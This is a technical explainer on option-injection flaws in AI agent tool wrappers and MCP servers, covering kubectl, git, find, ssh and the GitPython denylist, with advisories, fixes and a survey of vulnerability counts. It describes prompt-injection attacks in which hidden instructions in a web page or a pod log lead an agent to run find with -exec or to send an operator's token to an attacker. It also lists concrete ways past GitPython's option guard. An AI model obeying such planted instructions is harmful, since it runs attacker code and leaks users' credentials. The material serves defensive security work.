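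MITRE's *MCP Server Kubernetes has Argument Injection in its port_forward tool via space-splitting* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, which noted that a proof of concept exists but judged that an attack could not be automated. For the `git_diff` flaw, CISA noted no proof of concept but judged that an attack could be automated.

### The neighbouring functions were vulnerable too

The advisory says that every other function in mcp-server-kubernetes built its list of arguments directly, and it recommends the same for `port_forward`. It prints an example of the neighbouring code with the label "SAFE pattern":

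```javascript
execFileSync("kubectl", ["get", resourceType, "-n", namespace, ...], options);
```

The advisory's suggested repair prevents injection through spaces. It also keeps `namespace` from being read as an option, because kubectl takes the string after `-n` as that option's value. But kubectl looks for options where `resourceType` appears, so it reads a value with a leading dash as an option. The advisory's claim that the repair prevents injection "regardless of spaces or special characters in the input" is therefore wrong about leading dashes.

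On 10 July, OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026) listed that flaw in `kubectl_get`, `kubectl_describe` and `kubectl_delete`. The April advisory had named the files for `kubectl_get` and `kubectl_delete` as examples of safe code. By July the server had a check called `assertNoDangerousFlags`, but an attacker could bypass it by starting the resource type or name with a dash. The injected option could make kubectl connect to the attacker's server and send it the user's bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it. Version 3.9.0 contains the fix.

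So a user who followed the April advisory and updated to 3.5.0 still had a server with a serious option injection flaw. It is worth checking a function that differs from its neighbours, and the difference in `port_forward` did point to a real flaw. But changing the function to match the others counts as a fix only if someone has also tested the others with values that start with a dash.

### Parameters that invite options

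CAI's `find_file` function takes a path and, optionally, some further arguments for find. Without its type declarations and an unrelated parameter, it looks like this:

```python
def find_file(file_path, args=""):
    command = f"find {file_path} {args}"
    return run_command(command)
```

`run_command` uses a shell, so both parameters allow shell injection. Removing the shell would not be enough, because the code would still have to split `args` into separate arguments, and those could include a complete `-exec` action.

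This is option injection only in a loose sense, because the author meant `args` to contain options and find reads them as intended. The function gives the model access to everything find can do, so a prompt injection can use all of it. Rejecting `args` values that start with a dash would make no sense, because most legitimate values do.

According to OSV's *CAI find_file Agent Tool has Command Injection Vulnerability Through Argument Injection*, CAI runs `find_file` without asking the user because it treats `find` as a safe command. It classifies the command by the program's name, but whether `find` is safe depends on its arguments. The advisory's demonstration puts the instructions to the model in an HTML comment on a web page, where a person reading the page would not see them.

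A patch for CAI exists, but no release on PyPI contained it when the advisory came out in January 2026. OSV's entry, last changed on 29 June, gives 0.5.10 as the last affected version and doesn't list a fixed one. It is unclear whether later releases are safe, but users can check `find_file` in their installed copy. The patch link in the advisory's text leads to the old code, but the one in its reference list is correct.

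mcp-server-kubernetes had a function of this kind too. `kubectl_generic` accepted any options the model supplied and passed them to kubectl, until version 3.7.0 fixed this in June. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes an attack by someone who may run programs in a cluster but not administer it:

1. The attacker's program writes one line to its log, containing instructions for an AI agent.
2. An operator with wider permissions asks an agent to read the log.
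3. The agent follows the instructions and calls `kubectl_generic` with options that select the attacker's server.
4. kubectl connects to that server and sends it the operator's token.

The whole sequence worked on a test cluster with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent. This is useful evidence because the tests in advisories often cover only what happens after a prompt injection, on the assumption that the injection will succeed. One demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether other models would follow the same instructions.

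### What the faulty functions have in common

Most of these functions have at least one parameter that accepts any string, although only a narrow range of values makes sense. A host alias should be a name that the user has already saved, and a resource type should be one of the kinds of object in the cluster. The code could require the two port numbers in `port_forward` to be integers, which cannot contain a space or an option. When a function accepts any string instead, its safety depends on how the code uses that string later.

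The three MCP servers also have a similar history. Each had an advisory for command injection before the one for option injection:

- git-mcp-server put unchecked values into shell commands until version 2.1.5, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53107 Detail*.
- mcp-server-kubernetes had much the same flaw until version 2.5.0, according to an entry on releasealert.dev.
- mcp-ssh had a command injection flaw in versions up to 1.0.3, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Aiondadotcom/Mcp-Ssh package*.

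This is probably because developers usually fix shell injection by passing a list of arguments, which doesn't stop option injection. The advisories don't show when each later flaw entered the code, so it may have been there all along and been missed because the shell injection was more obvious. Either way, an old shell injection advisory for a wrapper is a reason to check how the developers fixed the flaw.

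### What the surveys count

To estimate how common option injection is, researchers would need a defined sample of servers and a count of option injection separate from shell injection. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both.

Two surveys of published MCP flaws count command injection but give no separate figure for option injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 records that mentioned MCP and kept 24 after removing duplicates, incomplete records and records in which "MCP" meant something else. It classes seven of the 24 as "command injection", which it assigns to CWE-77 and CWE-78, and has no category for CWE-88. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws, of which 27 are command injection.

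Even when a study's sample includes the flaw, the label can hide it. A paper by He and colleagues includes the `git_diff` flaw but attributes it to "unsanitized shell execution", whereas GitLab calls it argument injection. Their example attack contains shell commands, but mcp-server-git didn't start git through a shell, so git would have read those commands as part of a file name. They advise developers to start programs without a shell, which mcp-server-git already did.

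Automated tests can miss option injection. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests internet-facing MCP servers for command injection by sending them characters such as semicolons and backticks. A wrapper that passes arguments as a list would treat these characters as ordinary text, so the scanner wouldn't flag it, even if it accepted `--help` as an option. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and confirming flaws in MCP servers, defines command injection as CWE-78, where a server inserts a value into a shell command. That definition excludes plain cases of option injection.

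*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used static analysers, which examine code without running it, to check 222 MCP servers written in Python, and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). That figure counts every kind of weakness the researchers could match to a CWE entry, so it doesn't show how many servers had option injection.

The largest scan comes closest to showing how common the flaw is. *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser's study for the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories. The first agent reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. Another agent checked a random sample of 2,287, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 438 by hand, confirming 93.

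About 21 of those 93 flaws (22.5%) let an attacker run code, often through "command-line injection in a wrapper around a well-known command-line utility". Some of these could be option injection, but Oliveira and Fiser don't say how many. There could also be more than 21 option injection flaws in total, because one that overwrites a file might be in another category, and the agents may have missed some.

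The paper's overall estimate should also be treated with caution. It applies the share of the sample that were confirmed flaws (93, or 4.1%) to 19,000 repositories, which gives about 770. But the sample consisted of reported flaws, not repositories, and the 93 confirmed flaws seem to come from only 68 repositories. Applying 4.1% to the 15,000 reports that remained after the second pass gives about 610 flaws, in an unknown number of repositories.

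In a neighbouring field, *end of options* (2026) examines how package managers, the programs that install software libraries, pass values to git. It finds that only one of the seventeen that run git uses git's `--end-of-options` marker. Some of the other sixteen have other protections, so a program without the marker isn't necessarily vulnerable. The count shows that choosing a group of programs and reading how each one builds its commands can give a clear answer. A similar count for MCP servers would be far more useful than another total for command injection.

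### Why 758 records don't measure prevalence

GCVE, which collects vulnerability records from several sources, lists 758 under CWE-88. The list covers all kinds of software, and it includes some records it shouldn't and misses others, so the count is a poor measure of how common the flaw is in agent tools.

The list includes some records that shouldn't be there, such as one for Gogs, a program for hosting git repositories, which GitHub withdrew in December 2024 as a duplicate of another advisory. A single project can also have several valid records, as GitPython does for flaws in different functions. Databases often store the same flaw under two identifiers. For example, GCVE has one page for the CAI flaw under its GitHub number and another, GCVE (2026), under its CVE number. Anyone who adds up records from different sources therefore has to match them first.

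GitHub has not reviewed every entry it supplies to the list. One unreviewed entry, for a Lenovo program called Software Fix, describes the flaw only as one that might let a local user run code with elevated privileges. It doesn't mention arguments or options, so a reader can't tell whether the label is right. Unreviewed entries aren't necessarily wrong, though. The one for git-mcp-server describes the faulty parameters clearly.

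The word "argument" is also ambiguous. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, another page of the list, includes an argument injection flaw in a search plugin for WordPress, the website software. The arguments in that case are presumably database search settings rather than command-line arguments. CWE-88 also covers command-line flaws other than option injection, as the `port_forward` case shows.

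Other flaws are missing from the count because they have a different label. The CAI advisory has "argument injection" in its title, but GCVE's *GHSA-jfpc-wj3m-qw2m* (2026) lists it only under CWE-78, so it isn't among the 758. The mcp-ssh advisory also describes both kinds of injection, but it is included because it has both labels.

The number of records also depends on who has been looking for the flaw. The mcp-ssh flaw was found in a security audit of MCP servers. George Chen reported the git-mcp-server flaw and, according to VulnCheck's *MCP Server Kubernetes < 3.9.0 Argument Injection via kubectl Structured Tools*, the July flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes. If a few more people tested wrappers with values that start with a dash, the count could rise quickly even if the flaw were no more common. Even a corrected list would give only the number of published flaws, not how many programs people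 had checked and found safe.

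## What does the end-of-options marker stop, and where does it fail?

The fix for mcp-ssh put `--`, the end-of-options marker, before the host name, as Subversion's fix did in 2017. A wrapper's author only has to add one fixed string. In most command-line tools, the marker stops option injection if it comes before every value from the model. But git uses `--` for a different purpose, find has no marker that protects its starting folders, and some values are dangerous even when the tool reads them as operands.

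### One search with and without the marker

Guideline 10 of The Open Group's *Utility Conventions* defines the marker. A program should treat the first `--` that is not an option-argument as the end of the options, and everything after it as operands, even arguments that begin with a dash. Standard utilities that claim to follow the guidelines must do this.

The `search_notes` wrapper needs one more string in its list:

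```python
["grep", "-n", "--", pattern, "notes.txt"]
```

If the pattern is `--help`, grep receives the right-hand column instead of the left:

```
           Without the marker    With the marker
argv[1]    -n                    -n
argv[2]    --help                --
argv[3]    notes.txt             --help
argv[4]                          notes.txt
```

With the marker, grep reads `-n` as an option, reaches `--`, discards it and stops looking for options. `--help` is the first operand, so grep searches for it and prints the lines that mention it. The marker also prevents the problem Kerrisk described in 2004, where GNU's getopt finds options after operands. In `grep otters -- FILE`, grep doesn't treat the file name as an option even if it begins with a hyphen.

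Only the first `--` ends option parsing, so if the model supplies `--` as the pattern, the repaired wrapper searches for two dashes. In the original wrapper, grep would treat that `--` as the marker, use `notes.txt` as the pattern and search standard input.

The Open Group (2024) requires even utilities that have no options to accept and discard `--` as their first argument, because a particular system may have added options of its own. A wrapper therefore has reason to pass the marker to these tools too. But the requirement covers utilities "that do not accept options", so it arguably excludes a utility that has gained options as an extension, which is the case where the marker matters. geoffclare (2024), in *forward compatibility of utilities have options that extend POSIX*, confirmed that the standard doesn't settle the point and proposed a sentence that would.

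### Why git needed a second marker

Many git commands take revisions followed by paths, with `--` between them. In `git log main -- notes.txt`, `main` is a revision and `notes.txt` is a path. A revision therefore has to come before the `--`, where git still parses options.

Suppose a wrapper runs `git log VALUE -- notes.txt` and the model supplies `--oneline` as the revision. Git treats it as the option for a shorter format. With no revision given, git prints the history from the current commit, and the call appears to succeed.

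King (2019), in *--end-of-options marker*, proposed a separate marker for this. Everything after `--end-of-options` is a revision or a path, and `--` keeps its old job of separating the two:

```
git log --end-of-options --oneline -- notes.txt
```

git now looks for a revision called `--oneline` and reports an error if there isn't one. King was less concerned with making oddly named branches work than with keeping git from doing something dangerous or unexpected. An error is not always enough for that. `git rev-list`, which lists commits, refuses to run without a revision, but King pointed out that an injected `--output` would empty a file before the command noticed that the revision was missing. One of the tests in the patches creates a branch called `--output=yikes`, passes its name after the new marker and checks that no file called `yikes` appears.

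A branch name can start with a dash. `git branch` rejects such names, but King reports that the lower-level `git update-ref` accepted one, as did a server receiving a push. The mcp-server-git developers had a similar case in mind when they kept the leading-dash check alongside the revision lookup.

The git developers discussed two alternatives. One was an explicit option, `--revision=VALUE`, which would have handled even a revision called `--`. King thought it was clearer for a single value but awkward for a script that passes a whole list. The other, from brian m. carlson, was to allow two `--` markers, the first to end the options and the second to separate revisions from paths. A parser would then have to read the rest of the command line to determine which kind a single `--` was, and an attacker might be able to confuse it by adding more of them. A marker with a distinct name avoids this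 problem, and its length hardly matters in a script.

In the current manual, Git recommends `--end-of-options` for separating options from revisions. In commands that don't distinguish revisions from paths, it means the same as `--`. The manual also advises putting `--` after a revision even when no path follows, so that git can't confuse the revision with a file of the same name. For `git_diff`, the complete command would be:

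```
git diff --unified=3 --end-of-options VALUE --
```

If the value were `--output=/tmp/scratch.txt`, git would report a bad revision and would not write to the file. If it were `notes.txt`, git would also report an error, because the final `--` keeps git from treating it as a path.

If the value can only be a branch, adding `refs/heads/` in front of the name also keeps it from being read as an option, because the full name doesn't begin with a dash. This doesn't work if the value might be a tag or a commit hash.

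### Git commands that mishandled `--end-of-options`

King expected the marker to work in effectively every git command, but several have their own parsing code. One was `git rev-parse`, which looks up a revision and prints its hash. Scripts often use `git rev-parse --verify` to check names that come from outside the script. King (2020), in *rev-parse*, added the marker to this command and fixed a bug that made it accept a few options after an ordinary `--`. Before the marker was added, a value starting with a dash failed the check, but git still carried out the option first. King thought this was mostly harmless because the command's options only read data, but had not audited all of them. The safe form is `git rev-parse --verify --end-of-options VALUE`.

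Git's *parse-options*, a 2023 commit by King, describes more faults: `git reset`, `git checkout` and `git grep` rejected the marker itself, even in front of an ordinary name. For example, `git reset --end-of-options HEAD` stopped with an error about the marker's position.

`git fast-export`, which writes out a repository's history, had a worse fault. Its first parser removed the marker and passed the remaining arguments to a second parser, which read the untrusted value as an option. A wrapper that used the marker correctly could therefore still be vulnerable. The 2023 commit makes git keep the marker whenever a second parser might parse more options. If that parser doesn't recognize the marker, the command stops with an error, which King considered much better than silently treating the value as an option.

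That change exposed another bug. `git sparse-checkout`, which limits which files git puts in the working folder, treated `--end-of-options` as one of the paths to include, according to Git's *sparse-checkout*.

| Command | What happened to the marker | What happened to the value |
|---|---|---|
| `git rev-parse`, before the 2020 patches | git did not recognize it | git could read it as an option |
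| `git reset`, `git checkout`, `git grep` | git rejected it | Nothing, because the command stopped |
| `git fast-export` | The first parser removed it | The second parser could read it as an option |
| `git sparse-checkout` | git treated it as a path | git treated it as a path |

The release notes for Git 2.44 list the fixes for `reset`, `checkout` and `sparse-checkout`. A wrapper that relies on the marker should therefore require Git 2.44 or later, or test each command it uses on the oldest version of Git it supports. A test with an ordinary branch name is not enough, because `git fast-export` would have passed that test.

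Scripts sometimes need to put an option after a revision. Jiang (2021), in *revision*, proposed letting `git rev-list` accept some options after the end-of-options marker, to make ranges of commits easier to write. The current manual mentions no such exception, and it would be bad for wrappers, which need Git to treat nothing after the marker as an option.

### A marker after the value

The marker has no effect on anything before it. `grep -n --help -- notes.txt` prints the usage message just as the original wrapper did. This mistake is easy to make when a function gains a parameter. Suppose the author of a search wrapper worries only about file names and writes this list:

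```python
["grep", "-n", pattern, "--", filename]
```

The pattern is unprotected, and so, less obviously, is the file name. If the pattern is `-e` and the file name is `--help`, grep receives these arguments:

```
argv[1]  -n
argv[2]  -e
argv[3]  --
argv[4]  --help
```

When `--` follows `-e`, grep takes it as the pattern that `-e` requires and then reads `--help` as an option. This is why Guideline 10 refers to the first `--` "that is not an option-argument". The standard's rationale, also from The Open Group, gives a similar example, `pr -h -- -d`. `pr` formats text for printing and `-h` sets the page header, so the header becomes `--` and `-d` is still an option. An attacker who controls a value on each side of the marker can use the first value to disable the marker. Moving the marker in front of both values fixes the problem.

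### Values that belong to an option

If the model's value is a required option-argument, such as the pattern after grep's `-e`, it doesn't need a marker. Optional arguments are different. For example, the `--abbrev` option of `git describe` can take a number of digits, but Git's manual marks `git describe --abbrev 10 HEAD` as a mistake because git doesn't treat the separate `10` as the option's value. If a wrapper passed the number this way and the model chose `--all`, git would read it as a second option. A marker between `--abbrev` and the value wouldn't help, because git would then take the value as the name of a commit. The manual recommends joining the two, as in `--abbrev=VALUE`, which also kept `context_lines` safe in the old `git_diff`.

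Joining an option and its value into one argument only settles which option the value belongs to. If a wrapper lets the model fill in the value of ssh's `-o` or ripgrep's `--pre`, the tool still reads it as that option's value and may start a program.

### Tools that read `--` differently

The standard itself makes exceptions. `echo` prints its arguments, and under POSIX Programmer's Manual's *echo* it has to treat `--` as ordinary text, because old scripts depend on it to print everything they pass:

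```
$ echo -- hello
-- hello
```

The manual recommends `printf` for new programs. POSIX also requires `test`, which compares values and checks files in shell scripts, to treat `--` as an ordinary argument.

find is more of a problem for agents. It accepts `--` after its few real options, but under the rule in the manual page from findutils, the package that contains GNU find, a folder name with a leading dash still starts the expression. Voelker (2020), in *Double dash option (--) mentioned only in manpage, unclear/nonworking*, explains the result for a file called `-L`:

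```
$ find -- -L
find: unknown predicate `-L'
```

The marker stopped find from reading `-L` as an option, but find then looked for a test or action called `-L` and reported an error because none exists. It would have accepted `-empty`, which is a valid test. Voelker, who maintains find, considered a second `--` after the folders but rejected it because a folder could also be called `--`.

GNU's *Starting points* recommends putting `./` in front of a doubtful name or using an absolute path, because the marker "does not really work" with `find`. With the prefix, `find` treats `./-empty` as a path. The prefix also works for a file named `!`, which a check for a leading dash would miss. The wrapper should add `./` only to relative paths, because adding it to `/home/user/notes` gives `.//home/user/notes`, which refers to a folder below the current one.

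The other remedy is to keep the folder off the command line. Voelker proposed an option that reads starting folders from a file, and find now has it as `-files0-from`. emanuele6 (2022) gives 4.9.0 as the first version with it. A single dash after the option means standard input, so the wrapper can supply the folder like this:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["find", "-files0-from", "-", "-name", "*.md"],
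    input=folder + "\0", capture_output=True, text=True)
```

GNU find's `-files0-from` option reads a list of starting paths, each ending with a null character, which can't be part of a path. The wrapper should refuse any value that contains a null character, because find would treat it as two folders. According to GNU, find exits without searching anything if the list is empty, and treats an empty name as an error. Searching nothing when the list is empty is safer than the usual default of searching the current folder. The option is specific to GNU find, so a wrapper that must also run on a Mac needs the `./` prefix.

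### A second program without a marker

A marker protects only the program that reads it. If that program passes the value to another one, the second program looks for options again. Suppose an agent searches notes on a build server through this command, where the model supplies the pattern:

```
ssh build.example.org -- grep -n VALUE notes.txt
```

The `--` stops ssh from looking for options. ssh then sends the rest to the server, where grep receives `-n`, the value and `notes.txt`, with no marker. If the value is `--help`, grep prints its usage message. The command needs another marker for grep:

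```
ssh build.example.org -- grep -n -- VALUE notes.txt
```

It also needs correct quoting, because a shell on the server interprets the line before grep starts.

Similarly, `git filter-branch`, which rewrites a repository's history, uses `--` to separate its own options from those it passes to `git rev-list`. Keeping a revision name from being read as an option therefore takes both markers, as in `git filter-branch -- --end-of-options VALUE`. King found that this command passed the name correctly, but that `filter-branch` then also tried to rewrite the current branch.

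A value can also reach a second parser through a file. For example, a `--` on tar's command line has no effect on the lines of a list that tar reads with `-T`, so tar has `--verbatim-files-from` to prevent those lines from being treated as options.

### Operands that no marker can make safe

The marker makes a tool treat a value as an operand. That is no help if the operand itself can do damage. In each of these commands the marker is in the right place, and the model's value comes last:

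```
curl -s -- file:///tmp/scratch.txt
rsync -a -- notes/ backup.example.org:notes/
git push -- origin :notes
git restore -- *.md
```

The first command prints a local file, although the function's author may have expected only web pages. The second copies a folder to another machine, because rsync treats the text before the colon as a host name. An attacker who chose the destination would receive the files without injecting any option. The third deletes the branch `notes` on the server, because git treats a colon with nothing before it as a deletion.

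The last command overwrites every matching Markdown file with the version in the index, discarding unstaged changes. According to Git's manual, many git commands expand wildcards in paths themselves, so this can happen even when a wrapper avoids the shell. The global option `--literal-pathspecs` turns this expansion off.

`git clone -- VALUE` can still be unsafe, depending on the address given as `VALUE`. A `file://` address copies a repository from the user's own disk, possibly one the agent was not supposed to read. A `host:path` address makes git start ssh and connect to the machine given as `host`. An `ext::` address contains a command to run, which git refuses by default, with or without the marker.

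The marker also doesn't change the meaning of a single dash, which GNU's manual describes as an operand that some tools take to mean standard input. `sort -- -` therefore waits for input instead of opening a file called `-`. If a tool server receives its requests over standard input, as many MCP servers do, the tool could read the client's messages. The standard's rationale recommends `./-` for a file named `-`.

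A `./` prefix also stops rsync from treating the text before a colon as a host name, because rsync does this only when no slash comes before the colon. Git applies the same rule to `host:path` addresses. For URLs, curl's `--proto` option and git's `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` environment variable can restrict which protocols the tool accepts. The wrapper has to do any other checks on the value.

### Where the marker goes in each tool

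The last column gives what to use where a marker is missing, ignored or not enough.

| Tool | Does a marker work? | Where it goes | What else to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| git, with revisions | Yes, but it is `--end-of-options` | Before the first revision, with `--` after the last | Git 2.44 or later; `refs/heads/` before a branch name |
| git, with paths | Yes, `--` | Before the first path | `--literal-pathspecs` against wildcards |
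| git, with addresses (`clone`, `fetch`, `push`) | Yes, `--` | Before the address or remote name | `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL`; a check on the address and branch |
| ssh | Yes in OpenSSH; PuTTY ignores it | Before the host name, or before the remote command if the host is fixed | A check for a leading dash; another marker for the remote program |
| rsync | Yes | Before the first source | `./` before a local path, which also deals with colons |
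| find | Not for starting folders | Nowhere useful | `./`, an absolute path or `-files0-from` |
| ripgrep | Yes | Before the pattern | `-e` before the pattern, then `--` before the paths |
| tar | Yes, for names on the command line | Before the first file name | `--verbatim-files-from` before `-T`; `--force-local` if the archive's name may contain a colon |
| curl | Yes | Before the first address | `--proto` to exclude `file://` |

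ripgrep's manual treats `rg -e -foo` and `rg -- -foo` as equivalent searches for the text `-foo`. In a wrapper that also takes paths from the model, `rg -n -e PATTERN -- PATH` protects both values.

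## Why do lists of forbidden options keep failing?

The end-of-options marker stops a tool from reading a value as an option when it should never be one. It doesn't help a function that lets its caller choose options, because those options have to come before the marker. Programmers often protect such a function with a denylist, which refuses the options they know to be dangerous and accepts all others.

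GitPython, the Python library that mcp-server-git uses to run git, has a denylist of this kind. In 2026, eight GitPython releases, from 3.1.47 to 3.1.60, fixed ways to pass git a dangerous option despite the list. Some worked because GitPython and git read options differently, and others because some functions didn't check options against the list or because the list lacked some dangerous options.

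### How GitPython turns names into options

GitPython lets a programmer run git commands as Python functions and set options with keyword arguments, which have a name and a value. It converts them like this:

```
Python call                   Arguments that git receives
repo.git.log(max_count=5)     log  --max-count=5
repo.git.log(n=5)             log  -n  5
```

Python argument names can't contain hyphens, so GitPython replaces underscores with hyphens. It turns a one-letter name into a short option and normally passes the value as a separate argument.

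A program can also collect option names and values in a dictionary and pass them all at once. This is convenient for an application that accepts "extra git options" from its users, but it lets those users choose both the options git receives and their values.

### The guard and its first gap

In 2022, GitPython added the `--` marker to push, pull, fetch, clone and archive. The commit message advised programmers who expose GitPython's functions to users to validate the input, and warned that options such as `--upload-pack` and `--config` could let those users run code.

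GitPython 3.1.30 began refusing dangerous options by default. The *Changelog* warned that this might break existing programs. The release also began refusing repository addresses that select a remote helper, because accepting them was the flaw known as CVE-2022-24439.

The function `check_unsafe_options` compares the caller's options with a list of unsafe options for that git command and raises an error if one matches. The list for `git clone` had four entries: `--upload-pack` and its short form `-u`, which name a program for git to start, and `--config` and its short form `-c`, which change git's settings. A caller can turn the check off with `allow_unsafe_options=True`.

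Callers can pass options to `clone` as keyword arguments or as text in the `multi_options` parameter, but the guard originally checked only the text. Version 3.1.32 fixed this in 2023, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/GitPython package*, which attributes the flaw (CVE-2023-40267) to an incomplete earlier fix.

### Checks before the final spelling

The first flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-42215, arose because GitPython checked the names of keyword arguments before replacing underscores with hyphens. The check blocked `upload-pack` but not `upload_pack`, which GitPython then turned into `--upload-pack`.

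GCVE's *GHSA-RPM5-65CW-6HJ4* (2026) explains why the project's tests didn't catch this. They used the hyphenated name, which a Python programmer can pass only through a dictionary. The guard blocked that spelling but accepted the ordinary one. It also blocked `exec`, which has no hyphen and so is the same before and after the conversion.

A related flaw affected `multi_options`. GitPython checked each string in the list, then joined the strings and split the result at spaces. According to OSV's *GHSA-x2qx-6953-8485* (2026), a string that began with a harmless `--branch main` could therefore carry a `--config` option past the check. Version 3.1.47 fixed both flaws by checking the options at a later stage of processing.

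### Shortened and joined options

After that repair, the guard still didn't read options as git does. This is a simplified version of the code in 3.1.50, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3836* (2026) reproduces:

```python
def canonical(option):
    name = option.lstrip("-").split("=", 1)[0]
    return name.split()[0].replace("_", "-")

for option in options:
    if canonical(option) in blocked_names:
        raise UnsafeOptionError(option)
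```

The code removes the leading dashes, drops everything from the first equals sign onwards, keeps the first word and converts underscores. It then looks for an exact match among the blocked names. Git accepts more spellings than that:

| Caller's option | Name the guard looked up | What git read |
|---|---|---|
| `upload_pack` | `upload-pack` (blocked) | Nothing, because the guard stopped the call |
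| `upload_p` | `upload-p` | `--upload-pack` |
| `-uPROGRAM` | `uPROGRAM` | `-u` with the value `PROGRAM` |

The second row is CVE-2026-67325. Git accepts unique abbreviations of long options, but the guard blocked only the full name. Other abbreviations, such as `exe` for `--exec`, also got past it.

In the third row, CVE-2026-67324, the guard treated everything up to an equals sign or space as the option's name, so it didn't recognize a short option joined to its value. GitLab's *GHSA-v396-v7q4-x2qj* (2026) describes a test in which the guard blocked the long form but accepted the joined short form, and git ran a small helper script before the clone failed.

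Version 3.1.51 fixed both. Joined options are hard to recognize because a single dash can introduce several short options as well as a value. In `git clone`, `-nuPROGRAM` means `-n` followed by `-u` with the value `PROGRAM`, but `-buPROGRAM` means `-b`, which chooses a branch, with the value `uPROGRAM`. To distinguish the two, a guard needs a list of which of the command's short options take a value. GitLab's advisory therefore suggests keeping a record of the unsafe short options for each git command.

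### Functions that never called the guard

Before version 3.1.51, GitPython checked options against its list of forbidden ones only when it cloned, fetched, pulled or pushed. GitLab's *GHSA-956x-8gvw-wg5v* (2026) describes four other functions that passed a caller's values to git without checking them.

`Repo.archive` was one of them. `git archive --exec` also needs `--remote`, but a dictionary of options can supply both. GitPython had added `--` to this command in 2022, with a note that it might not be exploitable, but the marker came too late in the command to help:

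```
git archive --remote=. --exec=PROGRAM -- main
```

GitPython puts only the revision, `main`, after the marker. It puts the keyword options before the marker, where git reads them as options (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-3839*, 2026). The function `ls_remote`, which lists the branches of another repository, also accepted `upload_pack` without a check.

The other two functions had the same flaw as `git_diff` in mcp-server-git. `iter_commits` lists commits, and `blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Both put the caller's revision before the marker without checking it for a leading dash, so an injected `--output` could empty a file.

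The same gap explains why GitPython's guard didn't protect mcp-server-git. The server called `repo.git.diff`, which uses GitPython's general method for running git commands, and that method had no option check.

### An option inside another option's value

In July 2026, three days after GitLab published the advisories for 3.1.51, it listed another flaw, GHSA-r9mr-m37c-5fr3. This time the guard looked at the names of the keyword arguments and ignored their values. Suppose a caller passes the name `n` with `--upload-pack=PROGRAM` as its value:

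```
What the guard inspected:   -n
What git received:          -n  --upload-pack=PROGRAM
```

In `git clone`, `-n` means "don't check out any files" and takes no value, so Git reads the next argument as a new option. *GHSA-r9mr-m37c-5fr3* (2026) reports that version 3.1.53 blocked all the earlier tricks but not this one, which version 3.1.54 fixed.

The repair made the guard inspect the values of one-letter options too, but only when GitPython was going to pass the name and value as separate arguments. Turning off `split_single_char_options` makes GitPython join them into one argument. In that case, the guard again inspected only `-n`, while git received `-n` and `-u` combined behind one dash. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In gitpython* notes that the guard could by then recognize and block this joined argument, but GitPython never passed it to the guard. OSV's *CVE-2026-76220* (2026)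 lists 3.1.58 as the fixed version.

### Commit.count and a search for other gaps

`Commit.count` and `iter_commits` both run `git rev-list`. GitPython 3.1.51 added a check to `iter_commits` but not to `Commit.count`, as Wiz's *GHSA-p538-c434-8v24* points out. A caller could still pass `Commit.count` an option named `output` with a file as its value, and git would empty the file. VulnCheck's *GitPython before 3.1.56 Arbitrary File Truncation via Commit.count* rates this as medium severity (5.3) because the attacker can't choose what the file will contain.

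GitLab's *GHSA-3f7w-8rr8-f37f* (2026) describes a mechanical search for all remaining functions that passed keyword arguments to git without calling the guard, which found 14 places. The advisory reports two of them as dangerous, one that could overwrite files and one that could read a file into the message of a tag (a permanent name for a revision). Version 3.1.57 fixed those two.

But later entries in GitLab's list cover `Repo.init`, `IndexFile.remove` and `Head.checkout`, all of which pass keyword arguments to git and had no guard. They match what the search looked for, so they were probably among the other 12. If so, finding the unguarded functions was easier than judging what every option of each git command could do, and that judgment was wrong at least three times.

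### Dangerous options that were not on the list

A guard that reads every option correctly still lets a dangerous one through if its list omits it. `git clone --template` names a folder from which git copies files into the new repository, including hooks, the scripts that git runs at certain points. One kind of hook runs during the clone itself, so `--template` can start a program just as `--upload-pack` can. According to GitLab's *GHSA-6p8h-3wgx-97gf* (2026), the option was missing from the list for `clone` until version 3.1.54.

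Another missing option was `--separate-git-dir`, which makes `clone` put the repository's data in a different folder. *NIXPKGS-2026-2545*, a record in the security tracker for the Linux distribution NixOS, lists the omission as fixed in version 3.1.59.

The author of a list can easily think of only one kind of harm. The list for `git blame` contained `--output` and `-o`, which write files, but omitted `--contents` and `-S`, which read a file and can return its text to the caller. Version 3.1.59 blocked both reading options, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3788* (2026).

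Options that do harm only when combined with another may be the hardest to foresee. `--no-index` makes `git diff` compare any two files on the machine, and `-I` makes it ignore changed lines that match a pattern. A caller who can set both can test whether a private file matches a pattern, and recover a password by repeating the test with different patterns. NixOS's tracker lists 3.1.60 as the fixed version. Few people would put `-I` on a list of dangerous options, because it is useful for hiding trivial changes.

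### What a denylist has to get right

For each flaw, the table shows what the guard inspected and what git did with the same call. "Nothing" means the function didn't call the guard.

| Flaw | The guard inspected | Git parsed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42215 | The name before conversion | The name after conversion | 3.1.47 |
| CVE-2026-42284, `multi_options` | One string with a harmless beginning | Several options | 3.1.47 |
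| CVE-2026-67325 | A shortened name, as if complete | The full option | 3.1.51 |
| CVE-2026-67324 | A short option and its value, as one name | The option and its value | 3.1.51 |
| GHSA-956x-8gvw-wg5v | Nothing | Options from keywords or a revision | 3.1.51 |
| GHSA-r9mr-m37c-5fr3 | A one-letter name | That option and another in its value | 3.1.54 |
| GHSA-6p8h-3wgx-97gf | `--template`, which was not listed | `--template` | 3.1.54 |
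| GHSA-p538-c434-8v24 | Nothing | `--output` | 3.1.56 |
| GHSA-3f7w-8rr8-f37f | Nothing | Options that read or write files | 3.1.57 |
| CVE-2026-76220 | A one-letter name | Two short options sharing a dash | 3.1.58 |

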